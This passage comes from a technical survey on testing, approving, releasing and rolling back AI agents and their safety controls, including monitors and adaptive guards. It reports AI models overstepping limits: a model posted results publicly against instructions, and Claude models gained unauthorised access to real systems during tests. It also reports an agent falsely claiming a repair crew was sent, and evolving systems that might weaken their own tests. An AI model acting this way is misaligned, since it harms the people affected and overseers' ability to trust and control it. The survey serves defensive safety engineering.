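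These agents were small programs in simulated worlds with exact rules, which made it easy to find alternatives with identical scores. The benefit was much smaller for agents that talk to customers and use tools. When each method chose which memories to keep, violations occurred in 40 of 176 new conversations (22.7%) with the original check and 34 of 176 (19.3%) with DoppelVet. In the 24 cases where the choice affected whether a violation occurred, DoppelVet chose the safer memory 16 times and the original check did so 11 times. These results are encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

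The method also requires an environment that a team can restore exactly. That is practical in a sandbox with simulated mail and files, but difficult when a tool depends on a remote service that keeps changing.

### Revisions that pass separately and fail together

An acceptance test normally examines one revision at a time. Suppose the office team makes one revision that lets the assistant send share links to anyone in the supplier directory, and another that lets it update the directory from incoming mail. Each revision passes when tested without the other, but together they let a stranger add their own address to the directory by email and then request the price list.

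Sometimes two revisions that each improve safety work less well together than one does alone. SafeEvolve's revised prompt and revised skills each made Qwen3-4B safer. Combining them raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 3.40%, from 2.03% with the skills alone, and utility on AgentDyn fell from 15% to 10%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the combined text may restrict the agent too much during long tasks.

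In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of updates that create new dangers. They used existing methods to generate ordinary updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, the agent, built on Qwen3-32B, attempted each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both.

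A combination of updates was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three set-ups and could still do its work with each update alone. An eligible combination counted as a compositional failure if the agent became unsafe with both updates and the record of the run showed that their interaction was responsible.

| Test set | Combinations tried | Eligible | Compositional failures | Failure rate |
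|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

The Agent-SafetyBench tests covered 14 combinations on each of 13 held-out tasks, for a total of 182 cases. In 171 of them, the agent was already unsafe without the combination, or one of the updates stopped it from doing its work. The 18.18% rate is therefore two failures in the remaining 11 cases. Even if those 11 were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

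The AgentDojo rate might be very different for other work, because all 600 combinations use variations of one banking task, calculating a refund. The rates for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench also differ too much to give one general rate. The results still show that separate testing can miss real failures, even without an attacker.

Testing every pair of updates isn't enough either, because three updates can be unsafe together even when each update and each pair is safe. Zhang and colleagues found this in 15 of 138 eligible combinations on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. They classify the failures by the number of updates involved but don't report how many failures involved memory, prompts or skills.

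### Monitoring combinations as they occur

The number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 20 memories, 20 instructions or skills, and 20 tools has 9,200 possible combinations of two or three items from different groups. Adding one memory creates another 440. Most combinations will never matter, but the team can't know in advance which ones will.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of items that might affect one another. After an update, it looks for new connections only near the changed item, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are active. If all the items in a connection become active during the same decision, the monitor checks the proposed action before the harness carries it out.

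They compared the monitor with checking every action, retesting the whole harness after an update (as SHE does), and retesting only changes likely to affect behaviour (as HarnessLens does).

| Method | Failures on AgentDojo (of 157) | Failures on Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Failures on Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 22 | 2 | 19 | – |
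| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.5–139.5 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77.1–137.8 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17.4–33.8 |
| Monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19.8–32.5 |

The monitor was almost as safe as checking every action, but it checked only 20.1% to 33.6% of them. Utility was at least as high as with the other three methods. SHE's retesting is closest to an ordinary acceptance test of the complete agent. It caught most failures but missed those its test tasks didn't trigger.

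Even so, the monitor adds 20 to 30 seconds to each task, which a user would notice. Its checker also applied the same safety criteria that Zhang and colleagues used to score the results. A company has no benchmark that defines which actions are safe, so it would have to rely on its own rules or a guard that makes mistakes. The results are evidence that the monitor checks at the right moments, but weaker evidence that a company would see equally few failures.

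A team without such a monitor can test each candidate on top of every revision it has already accepted, rather than on the original agent. If two candidates are waiting, it should accept one and then retest the other. It can also look for revisions that touch the same data or recipients, as both supplier-directory revisions do, and write an attack that uses them together.

### Who should approve a revision

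Tests can show what a revision does on particular tasks, but the company has to decide whether it wants a customer to be allowed to see the price list. If the test counts the disclosure as legitimate work, a revision that allows it will look like an improvement, much as SHE's rule against installing apps did.

Revisions that allow more also need closer review than revisions that block more, because employees soon complain about blocked work but may not notice a gap until an attacker uses it. A reasonable division of approval would be:

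| Revision | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| A rule that only blocks more calls | Automatic, if it passes the regression set and utility stays within the limit |
| New wording for an instruction or skill, with enforced permissions unchanged | Automatic for low-risk work; a developer if it weakens or removes a prohibition |
| A new tool, a wider permission, an exemption or the removal of a control | A person responsible for the affected data or money |
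| A change to the tests, the judge or the acceptance limits | Someone who didn't propose the revision |

Software can distinguish the first and third rows for permission rules by using the same comparison that Progent's solver makes during a task. It would have flagged the sales-folder rule as an expansion even though the rule had a better average. A sales manager reviewing the rule might have known that the price list was in that folder.

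No solver can do this for written instructions, since a harmless-looking sentence may lead the model to take on more authority. Enforced permissions limit the damage only if they work. When Pei and colleagues gave their assistant read-only access to a mailbox, its request to write a draft still reached the simulated mail provider. The provider refused the request, but the assistant's own software should have blocked it first. A change of instructions can pass every test while a fault like this remains, so permissions need a separate check.

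Automatic approval also relies on the team being able to undo a mistake. Pei and colleagues deleted an entry from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes without activity, a new entry with the same information had appeared, apparently because the original message and conversation history were still available. Removing a bad memory may therefore require removing its source too, or preventing the assistant from rereading that source.

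The last row of the table matters because a system that can edit its own tests can pass by making them easier. Mao and colleagues recommend human oversight of high-impact changes and evaluators that the evolving system can't rewrite, but they don't define "high-impact" or test an approval process. Keeping the evaluator separate also helps when a model proposes revisions from recorded failures, because those records may contain an attacker's text. An instruction planted in an email could otherwise influence both the new rule and the decision to accept it.

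A person's approval isn't reliable protection by itself. Yan's participants approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. Reviewers of permanent revisions should have more time and fewer decisions to make, but they could fall into the same habit if they see only a summary and a better score. For the sales-folder rule, a more useful approval request would list the files that outsiders could newly receive, including the price list.

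## Releasing the agent and its controls together

An approved revision has no effect until it is running. Companies usually keep an agent's tools, permissions and rules in different systems and update them at different times. For example, administrators can change Google's plain-language rules without redeploying the agent's code, which Google Cloud lists as a benefit. This helps when a company needs to block something quickly. But when only some of the parts have been updated, the company is running a combination that nobody has tested.

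The harm this gap can do depends on the order of the changes. If `create_share_link` goes live ten minutes before the rule that covers it, the assistant can leak files during those ten minutes. Releasing the rule first avoids this, since the rule has nothing to block until the tool is live. The safe order is therefore to tighten controls before adding a capability, and to remove a capability before dropping the control that covers it.

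### A session still running on the old version

Removing a capability takes longer than it seems, because an agent may work on one job for hours. Suppose version 16 of the office assistant replaces share links with a customer portal, using a new tool called `publish_to_portal`. For simplicity, each tool in this example has its own rule.

| Time | What happens | Tools in use | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
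| 08:00 | An employee starts a long job on version 15 | Links | Link rule |
| 09:00 | The team starts enforcing the portal rule | Links | Both |
| 09:10 | New sessions start on version 16 | Links in the old session, portal in new ones | Both |
| 10:30 | The old session reads a planted instruction and tries to create an outside link, which the link rule blocks | Links and portal | Both |
| 12:00 | The old session ends, and the team revokes the assistant's permission to create links | Portal | Both |
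| 12:10 | The team removes the link rule | Portal | Portal rule |

If the team had swapped the two rules at 09:10, when the new version came out, the link at 10:30 would have gone through. The team therefore needs to know how many sessions are still running on each version. If it can't wait for the last old session to finish, it can end the remaining ones and restart their jobs on the new version.

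During the overlap, the controls have to work with both versions. If version 16 also renames the `recipient` parameter of `send_email` to `to`, the email rule has to check both names until noon.

### Calls that wait through an update

A tool call can also start under one version of a tool and finish under another, because the company may replace the program behind the tool while the call waits for a person's approval. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real releases in which this changes what the call does. If a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private.

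Rolling back from 1.4 to 1.3 can therefore expose code that the user expected to be private. Kim and Kang tested this by having a model write the call under version 1.4 and holding it while a standard deployment tool restored version 1.3. Every held call then asked for a public repository. (They recorded the requests locally, so no real repositories became public.)

Notifying the agent's software about the change didn't help either. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls to a tool invented for the test, and the tool's default recipient changed while the calls waited for permission. The software received a notice that the tool list had changed but kept the calls as written, and all 12 went to the new recipient. Some other tools changed their behaviour while their definitions stayed the same, so pinning the definitions would have missed the problem too.

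Kim and Kang's solution is to record, when the model writes a call, which version of the tool may run it. The record can also name one replacement version, if an analysis of its source code shows that this exact call would still have an acceptable effect. If *A*(*t*) is the set of versions that may run the call at time *t*, then

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) whenever *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁.

Later decisions can remove a version but never add one. The researchers compared this with simpler ways of handling six pending calls. After the change, three of the calls would stay private and three would become public.

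| Treatment of pending calls | Private calls completed (of 3) | Calls made public (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse all calls after the change | 0 | 0 |
| Allow all calls after the change | 3 | 3 |
| Kim and Kang's method | 3 | 0 |

Six calls are enough to show how the treatments differ, but not how often the problem occurs in practice. The method also needs the tool's source code and someone to review the analysis, which rules out many remote tools. A company without these can cancel pending calls at each update and have the agent propose them again for fresh approval. It can also have the harness fill in important options instead of relying on defaults. When the GitHub call explicitly asked for a private repository, both versions treated it as private.

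### One version number for the whole bundle

To avoid untested combinations, a team can give the model, prompts, tools, permissions and controls a single version number, then test and release them together. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists approval policies among the parts a release can cover, along with prompts, tools, permissions and the software that runs the agent. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, also includes the agent's memory.

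For the office assistant, the bundle might look like this:

| Part | What the bundle records | What can still change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact model name and settings | The provider's service behind that name |
| Prompts, skills and memory | Full text at the time of the test | Memories the agent adds while working |
| Tools | Approved definitions and program versions | The behaviour of remote tools |
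| Permissions | Roles and access limits of the assistant's account | What a role allows, if an administrator edits it |
| Controls | Rules, effect labels, guards and approval settings | Rules that someone edits outside a release |

The right-hand column shows the limits of a bundle. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models give customers very little version detail and don't specify behaviour that customers can test against. It recommends that each company write its own tests and adopt a model update only if it passes them. This works if the provider lets customers stay on an older model. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, the company can only repeat its tests regularly and look for changes in the results.

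Each session should stay on the bundle it started with, and the harness should record that bundle's number in the trajectory so that the team can trace a leak to the right combination of agent and controls. A team can keep old and new controls available together by never editing a released guard. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a platform that adds each new version beside the old ones and routes each customer to the version they use. This makes it easy to move customers gradually or return them to the old version, but customers who stay on an old guard miss the improvements in its replacement.

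An urgent fix can't wait for every old session to end, so a team can add it to the fixed ceiling described earlier, which applies to every session whatever its bundle. This may interrupt some old jobs, but it can't give any session a new power.

### Trial mode

A well-tested rule can still block legitimate work that the tests didn't include. In trial mode, a control checks real calls and logs its decisions but doesn't enforce them. Pal and colleagues run Uber's guard this way after deployment and use the results to find legitimate requests that its allowlist doesn't cover.

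Google recommends a similar trial run, called "dry-run mode" in Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway*, for its semantic governance policies. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the policy engine allows every call in this mode and logs a verdict with a reason. An administrator can read the log, reword rules that would have blocked legitimate work, and then switch to enforcement.

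In Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, a company first gives its agents identities, registers their tools and writes the policies. It then deploys the gateway that intercepts the agents' traffic, and compiles a report of calls that "would have been blocked" before it enforces anything.

Trial mode can be dangerous when a company adds a new tool, because a rule that only logs decisions offers no protection. If `create_share_link` goes live while its rule is in trial mode, the rule would log a leak of the price list but not stop it. A new rule should be in trial mode only while older controls still block the danger or while the tool is unavailable to real users.

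Google's setting also seems to apply to the whole policy engine, not to individual rules. A company that switched to trial mode to test an eleventh rule would therefore stop enforcing its existing ten, although separate controls such as access permissions would continue to work. Testing the new rule on a separate copy of the system would be safer.

Changes to these settings may not take effect immediately. Google warns that when its check of user intent is turned on or off, the change can take a few minutes to reach the policy engine. Before adding a tool, a team should therefore test the new rule by sending a harmless call that it forbids and confirming that the engine blocks it.

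Trial mode doesn't block any calls, so it also can't show how an agent responds when one is refused. A log of calls that would have been blocked shows where legitimate work might be interrupted, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish it.

### Release to a small share of sessions

The next step is to enforce the new bundle for a small share of real sessions, which is called a canary release. Lonkar recommends setting the release's limits in advance, including which results will stop it and who has the authority to do so. The new version also mustn't revise itself during this period, or the team will be monitoring a different version from the one it tested. For an agent that can change records, Lonkar suggests requiring approval for its actions or running it in a "shadow mode" instead of letting it act freely.

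The team should assign each session to a version, rather than each call. Kim and Kang ran old and new copies of the GitHub server together, and a router sent calls to either at random. Calls written for the new version became public when they reached an old copy. Keeping each session on one version fixed the problem.

A small release is good at finding common faults, such as a rule that blocks every attachment, but much less likely to find rare leaks. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 sessions a day, and the new version leaks data in one session in a thousand. If 5% of sessions use the new version, it will handle 700 sessions in a week, and there is about a 50% chance that none of them will involve a leak. A week without incidents therefore doesn't replace testing with attacks written for the new tool.

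Checking the results every day also makes false alarms more likely. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 50% chance of at least one in two weeks. Lonkar recommends either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed limits. For the office assistant, a sensible limit would be to stop the rollout after one confirmed leak, since a single public link to the price list can do the full damage even if only 5% of employees have the new version.

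Nobody has yet tested Lonkar's proposed design on a real agent. The paper's simulations test ways to decide whether an update is good enough, so they provide no evidence about how well a staged release prevents harm.

### Rolling back, and what it can't undo

When a new version causes trouble and the team goes back to the old one, it matters which parts they restore. Version 14 of the office assistant had no share links, and its permission rule covered only email. If employees complain that version 15's new rule blocks too much, restoring version 14's controls while keeping version 15's tools would reopen the original leak.

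| What the team restores | Result |
|---|---|
| Old controls, with the new tools still available | Links to outsiders go through unchecked |
| Old tools, with the new controls still in force | No links go out, but some older jobs may fail |
| Old tools first, then old controls | The combination that ran before, including any faults it had |

To roll back safely, the team follows the same order as for any other removal. It first disables the new tool, revokes its permission and ends the sessions that can use it, and then restores the old controls. It also has to cancel pending calls, because restoring an older tool can change what those calls do.

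Saved data can also cause problems. Version 15 may have stored a memory that share links are the best way to send files, and version 14 may be unable to read version 15's memory format. Lonkar recommends preparing and testing a recovery package before the release, containing the earlier configuration and tool versions, the routing state, and the steps for restoring or converting memories.

Restoring the old tools and controls does not recover data that has already left the company. Existing share links also keep working after a rollback until someone revokes them. The team can ask recipients to delete downloaded copies and can change any leaked passwords. Because these remedies are incomplete, Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a new version and applying stricter controls to them.

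### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a pause of this kind. A small group inside the company was using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it posted its results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to post them only to Slack. OpenAI then paused internal use of the model.

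The company then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

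Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited internal access several weeks before publishing the account and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal problems that tests miss, and that a company can withdraw a model, change its controls and bring it back in stages. It is much weaker evidence that the new controls work. OpenAI doesn't report how many actions the safeguards caught or missed, or how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work. The model may not repeat the same bad action in a rerun, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The company also changed the training, the monitoring and the user controls together,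 so it is hard to know which one prevented later incidents.

OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. A rating based on what the model tried to do might have been higher.

### Anthropic's staged return

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. In the three incidents that Anthropic had found in its own records, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. No other control was in place to stop the model when the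 isolation failed.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It brought each activity back under new conditions:

| Activity | Main changes | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber tests | A classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed |
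| External cyber tests | Partners must check the isolation before each test, state what is off limits and monitor runs continuously | Resumed |
| Higher-risk training environments | A similar classifier, adapted for training | Mostly resumed; some still paused for manual review or a better classifier |

This followed the safe order, because the new controls were in place before the risky work restarted. Anthropic had already used a longer freeze in April. It was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so it stopped all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze and reinstated each only after fixing it. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

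The August account describes the controls but gives no rates of unsafe behaviour before and after the changes. In a later assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. Testing a control on known incidents is useful, but the control may have been designed with those incidents in mind, so it could do worse on new ones.

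A company's own account also covers only the incidents it has found. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

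## Revising controls from feedback during use

Once the office assistant is in daily use, the team learns of its mistakes from reports. An employee complains that the assistant refused to send a brochure, or a customer asks why a price list is on a public page. The team can revise the controls in response, but unlike SHE and EvoSafeHarness, it can't rerun the same tasks to test each edit. In real use, each task comes once and any report arrives after the action, so a new rule can protect only later tasks.

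Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, state this condition formally. If τᵢ is the trajectory of task *i* and *f*ᵢ is the feedback on it, the controls for task *t* may draw only on

*E*ₜ = {(τ₁, *f*₁), …, (τₜ₋₁, *f*ₜ₋₁)}.

Real use is usually harder, because the formula assumes that feedback on each task arrives before the next task starts. A public link may go unnoticed for weeks while the assistant handles thousands of other tasks under the same faulty rule.

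### AGrail, an early adaptive guard

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that revises its own safety checks without waiting for feedback. The guard stores these checks in a memory, filed by the kind of action they apply to. Before the agent moves a file, for example, it may check whether the move would overwrite a file with the same name. When the agent proposes an action, a language model retrieves the checks for similar actions and may reword, merge or add to them. A second copy of the model carries out the checks, sometimes with the help of a tool. This second copy deletes any check that seems redundant, mistaken or likely to block legitimate work, and the rest stay in the memory.

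AGrail, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both models, stopped every prompt injection in a test of agents that operate a computer, and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. But it relies on the models' own judgment of whether a check is good. If they misjudge an action, they receive no feedback afterwards that it did harm, so they may repeat the mistake. The later systems described below learn from outside feedback instead.

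### SafeCoEvo's two speeds

SafeCoEvo revises its controls but leaves the agent's model unchanged. It can edit the written controls after every task, and it occasionally retrains a guard.

The written controls are a safety prompt, a memory of lessons, a set of skills, lessons about permissions, and guidance on how to treat the guard's verdicts. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and feedback and decides whether to edit any of these controls. In the prompts that Cheng and colleagues publish, the permission lessons are advice for the agent's model to read, not rules that code enforces.

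In one task, a user reported power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent's tools listed only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent noted it couldn't tell which was the northern one, but still sent a repair crew to Sector 1 and restored its power. A final check showed that no crew was on its way, yet the agent told the user it had sent one. SafeCoEvo stored two lessons from this. An agent should not change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and it should report what a check shows even if that means the task isn't finished.

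SafeCoEvo's instructions for the revising model include several safeguards against bad lessons. The model should make no edit if the evidence is too narrow or unreliable to reuse, and it may add a new skill only after seeing the same failure in at least three tasks. Lessons must not name particular tools or teach the agent to get around the guard, and each lesson lists the trajectories it is based on. However, the only automatic check on an edit is a format check. SafeCoEvo doesn't rerun earlier tasks to see whether the edit helps, so a bad lesson can affect the next task.

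The guard learns more slowly, through retraining. For each event the guard judges, the system saves the context, the proposed action, the verdict and later feedback on whether the event was dangerous. Retraining rewards correct verdicts and penalises wrong ones, with a larger penalty for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm.

The penalties for missed dangers and false alarms determine how likely danger must be before a guard should block an action. Suppose the penalty is 2 for a missed danger, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct verdict. If an action is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p* for allowing it and 1 − *p* for blocking it. The guard should therefore block the action when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one-third. With equal penalties, the threshold would be one-half. With no penalty for false alarms, the guard could avoid all penalties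 by blocking every action.

The training method also limits how much the guard can change, by capping the benefit of moving far from the previous verdicts in one update and penalizing drift from the original guard. These limits should reduce the effect of a bad batch of feedback, though Cheng and colleagues don't test that.

### Results over 1,024 tasks

Cheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, 404 from Agent-SafetyBench and 620 from Agent Security Bench. They retrained the guard, a four-billion-parameter model, once, after the first 512 tasks. For comparison, they also let SHE update its controls after each task.

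| Controls | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.71% | 22.66% |
| Fixed guard alone | 28.13% | 26.76% |
| SHE | 24.06% | 63.93% |
| SafeCoEvo, all controls fixed | 28.42% | 43.75% |
| SafeCoEvo, written controls evolving | 17.97% | 75.20% |
| SafeCoEvo, guard also retrained | 14.01% | 76.08% |

The paper's main claim is that SafeCoEvo reduces unsafe outcomes "by 10.05%" and raises task success by 12.15% compared with SHE, the strongest baseline. Both figures are percentage points. The rate of unsafe outcomes is 24.06% with SHE and 14.01% with SafeCoEvo, a relative reduction of about 42%.

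Most of the improvement came from the written controls. Retraining the guard lowered unsafe outcomes by another 3.96 points over the whole run, but it could help only in the second half, where the reduction was 7.81 points.

The results differed greatly between the two benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On Agent Security Bench, where every task includes an attack, SafeCoEvo lowered unsafe outcomes from 25.16% with fixed controls to 5.69% and raised completed tasks from 28.37% to 80.69%. On Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe outcomes fell only from 33.38% to 26.90%, and completed tasks rose by less than two percentage points. The fixed guard alone had fewer unsafe outcomes on that benchmark (24.07%) and completed almost as many tasks. A company worried mainly about its agent's own mistakes might therefore gain little from the whole system.

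### Unfamiliar scenarios

Cheng and colleagues then froze the controls and tested them on 300 held-out tasks. Of these, 200 came from four Agent Security Bench scenarios that were new to SafeCoEvo, and 100 were new tasks chosen at random from Agent-SafetyBench.

| SafeCoEvo's controls | Unsafe, Agent Security Bench | Completed, Agent Security Bench | Unsafe, Agent-SafetyBench | Completed, Agent-SafetyBench |
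|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 20% | 2% | 17% | 73% |
| Written controls evolved | 0% | 86.5% | 23% | 67% |
| Guard also retrained after 512 tasks | 0% | 88% | 23% | 68% |
| Guard also retrained on all 1,024 tasks | 0% | 85% | 17% | 72% |

Across both benchmarks, unsafe outcomes fell from 19% with fixed controls to 7.67% with evolved written controls and a guard retrained once. SHE's rate was 29.19%. The whole gain came from Agent Security Bench. On Agent-SafetyBench, the evolved controls did worse than the fixed ones until the guard had learned from all 1,024 tasks, and then the two performed equally. The difference of six unsafe outcomes in 100 tasks could be due to chance, but these results are no evidence that the lessons helped with new tasks of this kind.

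The Agent Security Bench result is impressive because the scenarios were unfamiliar. But all the attacks share a general design, pairing a user's task with an attacker's tool, so some of the lessons may be specific to that design. When Cheng and colleagues tried two other benchmarks, using only cases that an earlier DeepSeek model had failed, the gains were small. On AgentDojo, SafeCoEvo had no unsafe outcomes and completed 28.30% of tasks, the same as the fixed guard alone. On AgentHarm, its accuracy was 48.17%, compared with 45.26% for its fixed version. These percentages fit a set of 137 cases, so the difference would be four cases.

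The retrained guard improved slightly on two test sets of recorded agent runs. On one of them, the share of unsafe runs it caught rose from 72.75% to 75.51%, while the share of safe runs it correctly passed fell from 89.58% to 88.35%. This shift is expected when missed dangers are treated as worse than false alarms.

All these results depend on feedback that a company would rarely have. After each task, the revising model received the benchmark's official verdict on whether the run was safe and whether the task was complete. Where available, it also received the judge's explanation of what went wrong, with instructions to treat it as the truth. Cheng and colleagues also used 200 more labelled tasks to decide when to stop training the guard, and training past that point made it worse. Their tests include no wrong, late or missing feedback, so they show how much a system can learn from almost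 ideal feedback.

### LiSA: cautious rules from occasional reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback closer to what a company would get. Its guard allows or refuses each request and learns only from reports of its mistakes, and some of those reports may be wrong. The guard's model stays fixed, while its written rules change at the end of each day.

A stronger language model reads the day's reports and writes up to three broad rules. One such rule is that sharing general or public information is appropriate even for professionals in confidential roles. LiSA then merges rules that have nearly the same meaning. It rebuilds the whole set from the accumulated reports each time, because adding new rules to the old set would leave many overlapping ones.

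A broad rule can be wrong for some of the cases it covers. For instance, coworkers may usually share information to coordinate their work, but they shouldn't share a client's insurance details with colleagues who don't need to know them. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar cases in which some reports support allowing and others support refusing. For each group, it writes narrower local rules that describe how the cases to allow differ from the cases to refuse.

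The main safeguard is a gate that withholds a broad rule from the guard until enough reports support it. If *s* reports support the rule and *c* contradict it, LiSA represents its unknown accuracy θ by the distribution

θ ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

This distribution narrows as reports accumulate. The guard receives the rule only if the distribution gives at least a 95% probability that θ is above 0.55. For a rule with no contradictions, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)). Four supporting reports give 0.549, which just fails, and five give 0.607, which passes. With one contradiction, the rule needs about seven supporting reports to pass.

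Kim and colleagues simulated ten days of use with 50 requests a day on two tests about sharing private information, and five days with 60 requests a day on AgentHarm. They measured the guard's decisions on separate cases with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of refusals that are correct with the share of harmful cases refused, and does the same for allowed cases. The table gives averages over the three tests with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard.

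| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that never learns | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Guard that sees similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules without a gate | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules without a gate do well when every report is correct, but one wrong report can become a rule that affects many later decisions. With a fifth of the reports wrong, this method did slightly worse than showing the guard similar past cases. LiSA kept most of its gain, apparently because of the gate, since it scored only 0.854 without it. When the reports were correct, the gate made little difference to the average. Removing the local rules mattered more, lowering the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

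Two details weaken the gate. A new rule's starting counts include all of that day's reports, even those unrelated to the rule. If on one day six people report that the guard should have refused six unrelated requests, a rule about any one of those requests starts with six supporting reports and passes immediately. The local rules also bypass the gate, and two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create one.

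The simulated users were also unusually reliable. They reported every mistake by the end of the day, and the wrong labels were random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

### VEPA: rules that code can check

LiSA's rules are text, so a language model still has to interpret them each time. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, turn experience into rules that ordinary code applies. Their system describes each proposed action by eight kinds of information, including the action, the data, the recipient, the authorisation and the tool. Each field takes its value from a fixed list. A learned rule might be:

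```
refuse when data.sensitivity is confidential
        and recipient.affiliation is external
```

Some fields come directly from the tool call, and a language model, which can make mistakes, fills in the rest. Once the fields are filled in, the same action always gets the same decision. If no active rule applies, VEPA leaves the decision to another guard.

A language model reads the mistakes and proposes edits to the rules. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules, and VEPA tries up to 30 sets of edits per update. Code rejects any set that contains an invalid rule, or two rules that would give opposite decisions on the same action. Because the possible values of every field are known, the code can find these conflicts before such an action occurs. The language model then receives the conflicting pair as an example of what to avoid.

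Each surviving candidate gets one score for correcting the observed mistakes and another for preserving decisions that were already right. VEPA chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest. For example, a candidate that scores 0.75 for correction and 0.80 for preservation would beat one that scores 0.90 for correction and 0.60 for preservation.

Before a rule that passes these checks can decide anything, VEPA also estimates its error rate from all the labelled cases it covers. VEPA activates the rule only when the median estimate is 5% or less. This takes 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one, or about 51 with two. If later feedback raises the estimate above 5%, VEPA deactivates the rule but keeps it on file and can reactivate it.

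Because VEPA uses the median, a rule with thirteen supporting cases can still have almost a 50% chance of a true error rate above 5%. Being 95% sure that the rate is below 5% would take 58 supporting cases with no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active quickly. They also warn that the count can include the cases that inspired the rule, which makes the rule look better than it is.

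The main tests used recorded agent runs from three collections, with feedback on half the cases after each round. The table shows the final F1 scores.

| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the cases labelled | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Only 5% of the cases labelled | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10% of the labels wrong at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Wrong labels only on prompt injections | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

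VEPA's updates also turned fewer correct decisions into mistakes (3.8%, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 7.5% for AGrail). In a separate test, removing the code that checks proposed edits lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, while removing the requirement to wait for 13 cases of evidence lowered it by 0.03. The formal checks therefore seem to matter more than the evidence requirement, at least with this feedback.

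Most of the comparisons count only cases that VEPA's active rules covered, so they leave out the cases that were hardest to write rules for. By the last round, the rules covered about 80% to 89% of new cases in the three collections. Nguyen and colleagues also let a language model decide the remaining cases, and the rules and model together did best on the full set too. Several of the researchers had worked on LiSA, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

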